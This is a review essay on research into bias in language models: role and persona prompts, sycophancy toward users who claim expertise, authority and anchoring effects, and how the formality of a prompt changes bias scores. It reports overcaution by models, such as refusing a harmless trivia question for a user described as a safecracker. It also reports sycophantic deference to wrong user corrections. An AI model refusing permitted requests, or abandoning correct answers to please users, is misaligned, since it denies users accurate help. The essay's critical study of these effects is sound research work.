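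Some of the differences may be realistic. GPT-4o's characters matched the direction of all six predictions that the researchers found supported by several studies of real people, such as that women evacuate more often than men. But a split of 99 to 0 leaves almost no room for individuals to differ from their group. The results also contradicted each other. Characters defined by gender evacuated 73% of the time on average, and those defined by politics 39%, although real people have both a gender and political views. Someone using these characters to plan for a flood would get a different forecast depending on which trait the prompt mentioned.

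### Does a role make a model less fair to others?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing*, ran the largest test of how models treat other people while playing a role. In one example, they asked models whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs, and gave them the option not to choose. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B both took that option. When the question began "Suppose you are an Architect", GPT-4o mini chose the Asian architects and Llama 3 70B chose the European ones.

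The researchers used GPT-4o to generate 550 roles and 60 questions for each, 33,000 in all. After removing a few faulty questions, they put the rest to ten models three times each, and counted an answer as biased if at least two of the three attempts were biased. They then repeated the test without the roles. The table shows their counts as shares of all questions, across the ten models.

| Type of question | Biased answers with a role | Biased answers without a role | Difference, in percentage points |
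|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no ("Is group A smarter than group B?") | 6.2% | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Choice between groups, with an option not to choose | 42.4% | 32.4% | 9.9 |
| Open ("Why is group A smarter than group B?") | 49.7% | 36.2% | 13.5 |
| All questions | 32.7% | 24.8% | 7.9 |

Removing the role reduced biased answers in every model, by 14.5% to 36.2%. The average reduction was 23.8%, so about three-quarters of the bias remained without the role. On yes-or-no questions, however, removing the role made almost no difference overall, and four of the ten models gave more biased answers without it. Newer models also showed the effect. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, had the second-largest reduction, at 33.2%.

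These figures exaggerate how often failures would occur in ordinary use, and they do not estimate the effect of a typical role. The researchers asked GPT-4o for groups that might be especially likely to discriminate against others, and then for questions that would bring out those prejudices. This is a reasonable way to search for failures. The study also did not include an irrelevant role as a control.

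GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer to the open questions was biased, and the majority verdict matched that of human reviewers in 80.7% of the cases they checked. GPT-4o mini was also one of the ten models tested, so it judged some of its own answers.

The design also doesn't distinguish how a model treats a group from how it portrays its persona. One question asks the model to suppose it is a police officer and explain why it believes that people with tattoos are often in gangs. If the model supplies reasons, it may have become more prejudiced against people with tattoos, or it may be portraying police officers as prejudiced. Both could do harm, but they are different biases. A clearer test would assign a role that doesn't suggest prejudice and ask the model to make a decision about someone else, such as which of two matched applicants to interview.

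*When LLMs Imagine People*, by Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), tested a neutral role of that kind. They asked models to invent diverse user profiles and measured how closely traits such as gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with education, occupation, social class and interests. For example, the association between orientation and occupation would be strong if a model made most of its lesbian characters artists and most of its heterosexual ones engineers. Telling the models to act as an expert UX researcher, someone who studies how people use products, did not significantly change any of the 16 associations.

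This is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. Cao and colleagues describe their test as checking whether the role reduced bias, which suggests a one-sided test that could not have detected an increase. In such a test, a p-value above 0.5 means that the average moved toward more bias. All 16 p-values were above 0.5, and five were above 0.95, which would be significant in a test for an increase. The safest conclusion is that the expert role did not reduce stereotyping and may have increased it slightly.

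### Senior roles are more persuasive

Roles also differ in status, which can lead to authority bias, the tendency to trust a claim more because of the speaker's position. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested for this bias in conversations between two copies of a model in unequal roles, such as a school principal and a teacher. One copy tried to persuade the other, starting from arguments in an existing collection of persuasive dialogues. The researchers tested both the senior and the junior role as persuader.

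The senior persuader succeeded more often than the junior one in all six models, by between 1.6 percentage points (Llama 3.1 70B) and 6.4 (Phi-3-Med). In GPT-5, the senior persuader succeeded 18.2% of the time and the junior one 15.7%.

Swapping the roles makes the persuader the principal and the listener the teacher, and the persuader may also argue more forcefully after the opening turns. The advantage could come from a more confident persuader, a more deferential listener or both. A researcher could isolate authority bias by changing the persuader's title while keeping the listener's role and every word of the argument the same.

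Vijjini and colleagues also told the models not to show authority bias. In GPT-5, the senior persuader's advantage fell from 2.5 points to 0.2, and they conclude that this model is easier to control than the smaller ones. But the drop is a floor effect, because persuasion now rarely succeeded at all (1.6% of the time for junior persuaders and 1.8% for senior ones). In relative terms, the advantage fell only from 16% to about 13%, so the instruction seems to have made GPT-5 harder for anyone to persuade rather than fairer to junior speakers.

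Conversation can also weaken or reverse a persona's effect, which a test based on single answers would miss. In most of the models for which Vijjini and colleagues give turn-by-turn results, the senior advantage shrank slightly as the conversation went on. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes a stronger change, in which models with a persona sometimes produced text typical of the opposite persona once they began talking to each other.

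### Political personas and motivated reasoning

People often judge evidence in ways that favor the conclusion they want, such as one that suits their political party. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues as evidence that personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender can bias models in a similar way.

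Pate and colleagues tested whether models do this without a persona by repeating four political experiments with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law and learned which party supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The researchers gave the models the same information and questions, then checked whether the models' answers rose and fell across conditions as people's had.

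The models' answers mostly did not match the human pattern. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the highest score was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment. The same model scored −0.26 in another experiment. The researchers excluded some models because they declined to give an opinion too often, including Claude 4.5 Haiku in all four experiments. In one experiment, adding demographic details to the prompts for some of the models did not change the overall conclusion.

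These findings suggest that a political persona can produce a bias that a model without one does not reliably show. But a model told to be a committed Republican or Democrat may reject an unwelcome fact because it is imitating a partisan, just as a retail investor persona may imitate an amateur's mistakes. Asking the model both how the persona would judge a headline and whether the headline is true, much as Asaad and colleagues requested two scores, would help distinguish imitation from a change in the model's own assessment. If the persona changed only the first answer, the model would be portraying partisanship, but if it changed both, the role would be distorting the model's own assessment.

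### When the persona describes the user

Sorokovikova and colleagues found much larger differences when they gave the persona to the user. They first reused the multiple-choice questions, with the user saying "I am a female" or "I am a male", proposing an answer and asking whether it was correct. Whenever the results differed significantly, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that training may have made models more agreeable towards groups that are often stereotyped.

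They then had the user ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. The prompts covered junior and senior positions in five fields and differed only in the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons across four models, 111 (28%) showed a significant difference, compared with fewer than 1% in the original benchmark test. Some models advised women to ask for substantially less than men, and refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates. A "male Asian expatriate", who combined the traits with the highest averages, received significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee", who combined those with the lowest, in 35 of 40 cases.

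Describing the user may produce more bias than giving the model a persona, but the difference could also come from the tasks. An exam question has one correct answer, which limits how far a persona can move the response, while a salary request calls for a judgement with no fixed answer. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking for the same salary advice twice, with the demographic description attached first to the user and then to the model as adviser.

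Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that assistants with a memory can carry personal details over from earlier conversations, so the salary result may apply even when users don't restate these traits. Someone who mentioned being a refugee months ago, for example, could receive a lower salary recommendation today.

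## Does it matter how expert the user, or a quoted source, is said to be?

A prompt can also describe the expertise of the user or of a person it quotes. Small models accepted a user's mistakes about equally often whatever the user's stated level of knowledge, but the same labels often mattered when they described a third person. In one older model, changing the model's internal estimate of the user's education had a much larger effect than any label.

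### When deferring to an expert is reasonable

An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that gives it more weight than a beginner's is not necessarily biased. The right weight depends on how often the expert is correct and how sure the model already is. In an invented example, someone tells the model that the answer to a four-option question is B. A professor is right about such questions 80% of the time and a beginner 40%, with errors spread evenly over the other options. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's initial probability for each option by the chance that this person would say B if that option were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

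| Invented figures | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Model fairly sure of A | 70% | 10% |
| ... after the professor says B | 33% | 57% |
| ... after the beginner says B | 64% | 18% |
| Model almost certain of A | 99% | 0.3% |
| ... after the professor says B | 95% | 4% |

The model should switch to B only when it is fairly sure of A and the professor disagrees. Switching when the beginner disagrees, or when it is almost certain of A, would be a bias. Agreeing equally often with both people would also be a bias, because a model that ignores expertise must be giving at least one of them the wrong weight.

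Deference is also a bias when the person's status has no bearing on the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that suggest an option without giving the model a reason to choose it. In one, a professor is "really hoping" that a certain option is correct, which expresses a wish rather than a judgement. In another, users offer an answer but say they are nearly always wrong about such things.

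### A label that did little and an estimate that did a lot

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In one condition, the user added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". In three others, the user also claimed a beginner, intermediate or advanced level of expertise, for example as a novice who had just started exploring statistics or an expert with a deep understanding of algebra.

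With the opinion alone, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of this agreement isn't sycophancy, because a model guessing at random would choose that option 25% of the time. Simply mentioning an option might also make a model more likely to pick it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* controls for this with a sentence that names an option without endorsing it.

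Wang and colleagues report that the user's stated expertise changed how often a model agreed with them by no more than 4.4 percentage points, but their detailed results show larger ranges in two models, 4.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B and 7.2 in Pythia 6.9B. Only Pythia agreed more often with advanced users than with beginners. The other six models agreed with advanced users equally often or slightly less.

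A 2026 forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, seems to show the opposite. It builds on work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that a Llama model estimates a user's age, education and income during a conversation. These estimates are part of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A simple detector can read the education estimate from the activations, and shifting the activations along the corresponding direction raises or lowers that estimate without changing the text of the conversation.

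The experiment used 1,000 grade-school maths problems and Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023. In each conversation, the model had already given the correct answer, and the user confidently insisted on a wrong one. A follow-up swapped the two answers, so that the model had made the mistake and the user was right.

| Internal estimate of the user | Model accepts a wrong correction | Model accepts a valid correction |
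|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 62% | 86% |
| Pushed towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Pushed towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Pushed equally far in a random direction | no change | 85% |

Pushing the activations in a random direction made almost no difference, so disturbing them was not enough to produce the effect. The model rejected 36% of valid corrections from users it took to be uneducated, compared with 0.5% from users it took to be educated.

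Commenters disagreed about whether this was a fault. One argued that a coding assistant should work out whether a user who disagrees with it is a good programmer, and back down if so. The post's author replied that Llama had not tried to work anything out. The user gave no argument, and the model's replies were shortest when it conceded most often, which suggests that it wasn't rechecking the sum. On this view, a user's identity may affect whether a model rechecks its answer, but the result of the check should decide whether the answer changes.

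These figures allow a rough test of whether the extra deference would improve accuracy. If a share *p* of a user's corrections are valid, the model gives the right answer in 0.86*p* + 0.38(1 − *p*) of cases when its estimate of the user's education is left alone, and in 0.995*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) when it treats the user as educated. Deference therefore improves accuracy only if *p* is above about 0.72. Educated users who object to simple arithmetic may well be right that often, so the deference could help overall, but it would do so by accepting nearly all their corrections, including 97% of the invalid ones.

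### Why a written label may do less than an inferred trait

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that labels have less effect than inferred traits. They used different models and tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, users gave an opinion before the model answered, while in the Llama experiment they objected afterwards. One experiment varied users' knowledge of a subject, and the other varied their general education.

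Still, a label may have less effect than pushing the activations because it hardly changes the model's estimate of the user. In the two models that Wang and colleagues examined internally, the activations for beginner, intermediate and advanced users largely overlapped. Pushing the activations sets the estimate directly, possibly further than a real conversation would. If educated users in the detector's training data also sounded more confident or formal, the push could change the model's estimate of those traits too.

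*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) blames the labels, because they described a level of skill rather than a recognised position, such as board-certified physician, and because the user's field did not match the question's. Models may also discount users' claims of expertise, since anyone can make them. Expertise inferred from a user's vocabulary or the content of earlier questions would be harder to fake.

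A researcher could test these explanations by adding "I have a university degree" to the Llama conversations, then measuring both the internal estimate and how often the model gives way. If the estimate barely changed, the model would not have picked up the label. If the estimate changed but the model gave way just as often as before, the large effect of the push probably came from its strength or from other traits.

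Stated expertise does affect some larger models. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), users challenged a model's answers to economics questions neutrally, assertively or as an expert in the field. Models were generally more likely to give way as the user's authority increased. Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B became more likely to give way overall, whether or not they were unsure. In GPT-5.4, authority only strengthened the link between the model's uncertainty and its likelihood of giving way. This is closer to the reasonable pattern in the Bayesian example, where the professor's opinion matters most when the model is unsure. Olmo 3.1 32B showed both effects.

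### Facts that depend on who is asking

Users often describe themselves without offering an opinion. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions change a model's accuracy on factual questions. A model treats people unequally if two of them ask the same question and only one gets the right answer because of how they described themselves. This differs from sycophancy because the user has given no view to agree with.

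The researchers tested three Claude models with users at three levels of authority. For example, the user asking about a scientist who studied biological rhythms was a school student with a science project, a graduate student or a medical historian who had written books on the subject. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did not differ significantly between levels on any of the five question sets. The accuracy of the older Claude 3 Sonnet differed between the highest and lowest levels on four of the five, but by less than five percentage points. It was more accurate for the expert on PhD-level science questions and for the school student on the other three.

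Describing a user's background or attitude to evidence had much larger effects than describing their expertise. On trivia questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0% when the prompt described a user with an unrelated background, such as an aspiring shipbroker, and to 49.4% when it described a credulous user, such as a reader who never checks sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 92% on these questions in both cases, but on a harder set of short factual questions its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for credulous users and to 16.0% for sceptical ones.

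To find out why unrelated user backgrounds reduced accuracy, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding one changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it did not know something, often after answering correctly when the prompt described no user. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model refused to tell a user described as a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, saying it could not help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model took on the user's identity, for example answering as an orthodontist who could not be expected to know about rivers.

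All these figures come from tests with a system prompt that told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The effects were usually larger without it. On the short factual questions, an unrelated background changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% in relative terms without the system prompt and by 0.3% with it.

### The same user, described in a different place

Neumann and colleagues had each model describe 50 demographic groups to users from each of those groups, stating the user's identity in either the user message or the system prompt. For each group described, they measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that different users received, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap was wider when the identity was in the system prompt, by 0.335 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.127 in GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference.

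When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation. It told a user identified as a nationalist that centrists lack courage and conviction. When users stated these identities themselves, the model gave both a similar, neutral description of centrists.

However, the system prompt and the user's message also differed in wording. The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity. The system prompt named the identity and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could easily have produced the partisan descriptions of centrists by itself. The experiment shows that a realistic system prompt can increase bias, but not that the increase comes from putting the identity there instead of in the user's message. Using the same two sentences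 in both places would separate the effects.

The study also compares prompts that state the user's group with prompts that only imply it by describing what the user likes, does and values. When the models ranked cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant, implied identities generally changed the rankings more than stated ones. Stated identities had more influence on the descriptions of groups.

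### Quoting an expert

Wang and colleagues also attributed the wrong opinion to someone else, changing "I" to "they" and keeping the same kinds of description. All seven models agreed with a third person less often than with the user, by an average of 13.6 percentage points. But the person's stated expertise now made a clear difference in some models.

| Agreement with the wrong answer | User: beginner → advanced | Third person: beginner → advanced |
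|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0% → 39.5% | 23.5% → 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% → 45.8% | 23.9% → 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6% → 61.9% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% → 77.8% | 51.4% → 60.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% → 64.3% | 43.1% → 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% → 58.5% | 45.8% → 47.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% → 88.1% | 77.0% → 70.6% |

The four "Instruct" models, which have extra training to follow instructions, agreed 6 to 11 points more with a third person described as advanced than with one described as a beginner. The other three models showed no consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that models ignore expertise, but this seems to hold only when users describe their own expertise. The results also weaken the argument that the labels failed because they lacked credentials, since similar descriptions worked when applied to someone else.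 Models may give little weight to users' claims about themselves, or their tendency to agree with the user may be strong enough to hide the effect of expertise.

The level of a source's formal credentials also matters. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attributed answers to sources at several levels of expertise, and models followed the source more as the level rose, whether it was right or wrong. Correct endorsements improved accuracy, but models also became more confident in their errors when a highly qualified source was wrong, for example when a board-certified physician endorsed an incorrect answer to a medical question.

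Agreeing with users and deferring to sources may therefore be separate tendencies, and *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) puts the two in conflict in a single prompt, where a university professor gives one answer and the user believes another. A model that mainly lacks evidence should side with the professor, while one that mainly accommodates the user should not.

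### Forecasts from "experts" as anchors

An expert's estimate can also act as an anchor. An early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a game in which players predict everyday events. One question asked for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. The prompt included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F from "Tom from PTF" (the name of the game) or 76°F from "Sally from PTF".

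Changing the prediction by 16 degrees changed GPT-4o's average answer by 15.3 degrees. On all 12 questions of this kind, all three models' answers moved towards the prediction. GPT-4o's answer typically moved by about 95% of the difference between the two predictions. On 42 questions where the anchors were facts, such as the highest and lowest share price on a day the previous week, it typically moved by only 13% of the difference between the anchors.

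Lou and Sun conclude that models are especially easy to bias with expert opinions, but their comparison does not isolate expertise, because a forecast answers the question more directly than last week's lowest price does. The prompt also left out the forecasters' qualifications, giving only their names and the game. Attributing the same forecast to a meteorologist and to a passer-by would show how much the source's expertise mattered.

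Following a forecast may also be sensible when the model has little else to go on. On eight questions, the answer GPT-4 gave without any forecast lay between the two forecasts. When it saw both forecasts on those questions, its answers stayed close to the ones it gave without them, as they would if it were averaging the evidence reasonably. The models showed bias more clearly when they kept following a single forecast after Lou and Sun told them to ignore it. With that instruction, GPT-4o's answers to the temperature question differed by 15.6 degrees, slightly more than without it. These models are old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

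### Trust in human experts and in algorithms

People often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms outperform human experts. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models from 2024 for the same bias in two ways. They first asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model gave the human experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

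They then showed the models ten predictions by each, with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one or the other. In the heart disease task, the choice was between a cardiologist and an algorithm. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the researchers varied which was more accurate. This is a good test of bias because only the track record should affect the bet.

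The models now favoured the algorithm. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that the smaller language model in each family backed the better predictor about 78% of the time when that predictor was an algorithm, and 31% when it was a human. When both predictors were algorithms with arbitrary names, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the difference.

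Most of this contradiction between ratings and bets disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. Average trust ratings were now close to equal, and when a model rated the two differently, it more often favoured the algorithm. The smaller models bet on the better predictor about 98% of the time when it was an algorithm and 93% when it was a human, so the gap shrank from 46 points to 5. Part of that drop is a ceiling effect, since the models now rarely chose wrongly. In log odds, the gap fell only from 2.04 to 1.46, although the newer figure is uncertain enough that there may be no preference (p = 0.06).

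### A person, you or a close friend

A model might also change its judgement depending on whose prospects it is assessing. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) separately asked models for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%. If a model gives 60% for success and 50% for failure, its score is +10, which the researchers call optimism. A positive score could also mean that the model overestimates whichever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4, which scored +10.0, gave above-average probabilities to both good and bad outcomes.

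The researchers then described the same situations as happening to "a person", to "you" or to "a close friend" who asks for advice. This changed the result by less than two points in both models they tested. But replacing one sentence of bad news about the situation with one of good news raised GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 25.8. That sentence contained relevant information, so the change is not itself a bias.

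Cho and Koshiyama take the perspective result as evidence that the bias does not come from sycophancy. But "you" refers to the model, and the close friend is the model's friend, so none of the three versions is about the user's plans. The benchmark's usual system prompt also describes the model as an outside observer, which would have weakened the "you" version if the prompt was kept. A question that began "I am planning to open a shop" would better test whether models are more optimistic about a user's prospects.

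## Does a formal or casual prompt change the size of a bias?

Formal and casual prompts often produce biases of different sizes, but neither reliably produces the smaller one. Presenting a decision as a formal list of facts reduced discrimination in an early Claude model. In a test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, formal and informal wording both lowered the score. Framing a stereotype as gossip made some models more likely to choose it and others less likely.

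A casual prompt usually differs from a formal one in more than its wording. Suppose a landlord types "shud i rent to this guy, he seems ok". The spelling is casual, the setting seems to be a private rental rather than a company's application process, and the model might infer that the writer is young or has little education. Any of these could change how the model treats the applicant, and few experiments vary only one of them.

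Every prompt has some register, so it is hard to choose a neutral condition. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' replies in settings such as school, news and a vlog. Replies in the "neutral" setting were about as formal as those for news and school. A study that compares casual prompts with "neutral" ones may therefore be comparing them with formal ones.

### One decision, written seven ways

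In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 yes-or-no decisions, each about a person, such as whether to approve a rental application or grant a visa. "Yes" always favoured the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender, and measured how each changed the log odds of a "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man. On this scale, +1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. In the original wording, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

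They then had a language model rewrite each question in six other styles.

| Rewrite | What changed | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Formal list | Facts in bullet points, in a detached style | Smaller |
| Emotional | Added phrases such as "This choice is incredibly important" | Larger |
| Sloppy | Spelling mistakes, lowercase letters and missing words | Same general pattern |
| First person | The decision-maker asks, as "I" | Same general pattern |
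| Pro-con list | Facts under two headings | Same general pattern |
| Coded language | Hints at a preferred type, such as "clean-cut all-American" | Same general pattern |

No style reversed the direction of the discrimination, but its size varied about as much between styles as between the instructions the researchers tried as remedies, such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal. Because the researchers used log odds, floor and ceiling effects are unlikely to explain these differences.

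The formal list changed the layout as well as the tone. In the sample rewrite, the applicant's age, race and gender have their own line, labelled "Basics", so the model may have treated them differently from details within a paragraph. A formal paragraph without bullet points would have separated the effect of tone from that of layout. The emotional version also mentions how much the choice matters, so it is partly a test of stakes. The sloppy version can also change the facts, because its spelling mistakes in the sample include writing "quite" for "quiet" when describing the tenant.

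Politeness doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) measured stereotyping at eight levels of politeness. GPT-4 was least biased at level 6, and Llama 2 70B at level 2, which uses informal commands. At the rudest level, Llama 2 70B often refused to answer, and the researchers counted these refusals as a form of bias.

### Lower scores for informal and formal rewrites

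In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to change style while keeping content the same. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, where one expresses a stereotype and the other names a different group. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 50%. A small language model rewrote the sentences in a more formal or informal style, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning.

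| Model | Original score | Change with informal rewrite | Change with formal rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.69% | −6.27 | −1.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.38% | −6.87 | −3.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.24% | −8.33 | −2.98 |
| OPT 2.7B | 65.45% | −7.99 | −6.33 |
| OPT 6.7B | 67.51% | −7.58 | −7.75 |
| OPT 13B | 68.32% | −5.87 | −5.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.09% | −6.94 | −3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.24% | −4.07 | −2.79 |

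Zhao and colleagues emphasise the reductions from informal wording, but formal rewrites also lowered the average score in every model. The mean drop was 4.2 percentage points for formal rewrites and 6.7 for informal ones, so more than half of the informal effect may come from rewriting itself. In two of the OPT models, the formal rewrite lowered the score slightly more than the informal one did. Rewriting may lower the score because some rewritten pairs no longer differed only in the group they named. Other differences in wording would then influence which sentence the model preferred, which would tend to pull the score towards 50%.

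Adding a phrase at the start of the sentence, such as "It's important to acknowledge that:", changed the average score by less than two points in every model. The same phrase had a much larger effect on WinoBias, a test in which the model must work out which of two people, such as a lawyer and a hairdresser, "he" or "she" refers to. WinoBias measures how much more accurate the model is when the answer fits a gender stereotype. On one of its two types of question, the phrase widened that gap in all eight models. In OPT 13B, the gap more than doubled, from 11.2 to 24.3 points.

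These models are small and old, and CrowS-Pairs measures the probability they assign to a sentence, not how they answer a user. Two studies of Chinese prompts used much newer models. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5, how many people in society hold a given stereotype, on a scale from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone). With formal wording, every model gave higher estimates for stereotypes about the usual target group than for the same statements about a comparison group. Slang, emoji and similar changes lowered the estimates for the target group by 0.31 to 0.69 points in five of the six models.

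That drop does not show that the bias shrank, because Zhou rewrote only the statements about the target group. Slang might have lowered the estimates for the comparison group just as much.

The second study, *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026), varied the style for both groups. It had five models rate associations between groups and traits. With formal wording, three of the models showed a significant gap between groups. With social-media wording, or with irony that mocks a view by pretending to endorse it, the gaps were mostly close to zero. But when the models continued a text, the social-media and ironic styles both led to more biased writing on average than formal wording did.

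The result for free text depends on another language model's judgment of how biased the writing was, and irony is hard to judge. In a separate test, Zhou asked the five models to label statements as toxic, discriminatory or misinformation. Their error rate rose from 10.9% with formal wording to 23.5% with ironic wording. Human annotators also disagreed much more about the ironic statements. Changing the register can therefore affect the measurement of a bias as well as the bias itself.

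### Stereotypes as gossip

*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the wording in standard English and changes the situation. Each item comes from StereoSet, an older test, and offers a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated option. Basu and Chakraborty kept these options fixed and added an introduction that varied the country, the year, the style of speech and whether an observer was similar to "you". In the gossip style, someone has mentioned the claim in passing. An intermediate style presents it as conversation, and in the direct style "you" state it yourself.

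The study reports results for 13 models. Six of them answered 50 items in every combination of 12 countries, 5 years, 3 styles and 2 observers, or 360 versions of each item. A larger test used 4,229 items but only 72 combinations, plus two simpler versions for comparison.

To summarise how much a model's answers depend on each feature, they calculate its dispersion. For style, they take one item and find how often the model chose the stereotype in each style. They then calculate the standard deviation of those rates and average the result over all items:

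dispersion for style = average over items of SD(gossip rate, conversation rate, direct rate)

If a model chose the stereotype in 80% of the gossip versions of an item, 70% of the conversation versions and 60% of the direct ones, the standard deviation would be about 8 percentage points. Dispersion does not depend on the direction of the difference, so an item where gossip adds 20 points and another where it removes 20 both increase it, although they cancel out in the average difference between gossip and direct speech.

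On the 50 items, gossip raised the rate of stereotype choices by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with the direct style in five of the six models. The observer mattered more in two of them, where a dissimilar observer raised the rate by 13.3 points (DeepSeek v3.2) and 11.7 points (Grok 4.1), compared with 0.1 points in Claude Haiku 4.5.

The larger test casts doubt on some of these effects. On sentence-completion items, gossip now lowered stereotype choices by 1.5 to 2.6 points in both Llama models and Mistral 7B, but it made almost no difference on average across all eight models (−0.2 points). Two models were in both tests, so their sentence-completion results are easy to compare.

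| Change in stereotype choices, in percentage points | 50 items | 1,847 items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5: gossip instead of direct speech | +4.1 | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: dissimilar instead of similar observer | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Grok 4.1: gossip instead of direct speech | +1.0 (not significant) | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1: dissimilar instead of similar observer | +11.7 | −0.7 (not significant) |

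Grok's average observer effect disappeared, but its dispersion was still 8.8 points, so the observer probably kept shifting individual items in opposite directions. The effect was +6.5 points on the other type of item, where the model chooses the next sentence. DeepSeek was not included in the larger test, so its observer effect, the largest in the study, is based on 50 items.

All these figures come from a question about which option "most people would consider typical", so a model that picks the stereotype may be reporting a common belief rather than endorsing it. A model might also reasonably predict more stereotypes in gossip than in a statement someone has to stand behind. Basu and Chakraborty accept that the test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, but argue that answers this sensitive to context still make a single bias score unreliable.

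In the two Llama models and Mistral 7B, an introduction that gave a place and a year lowered stereotype choices by 3 to 17 points on average, a larger change than gossip made in either direction.

### The same necklace in a blazer and in a recycling yard

A formal setting can also change how a model judges an object. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) photographed a $2.43 necklace in four settings and asked models to estimate its price. In the formal photograph, the wearer has on a tailored blazer and stands by a wood-panelled wall. In another, she wears casual clothes in a recycling yard. A third shows the necklace at a party, and the fourth shows it lying flat with nobody in the picture. In a separate version, the models read descriptions of the settings instead of seeing the photographs.

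| Ratio of average price estimates | Formal to yard, photographs | Formal to flat, photographs | Formal to yard, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 3.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.23 (not significant) | 1.87 | 2.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.57 | 2.28 | 2.79 |

Claude Fable 5 valued the necklace at about $62 in the formal photograph and $19 in both the yard photograph and the flat one. Each average comes from about ten attempts at most, and Lee did not correct for the number of comparisons. The larger ratios are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. They all concern one necklace and one wearer.

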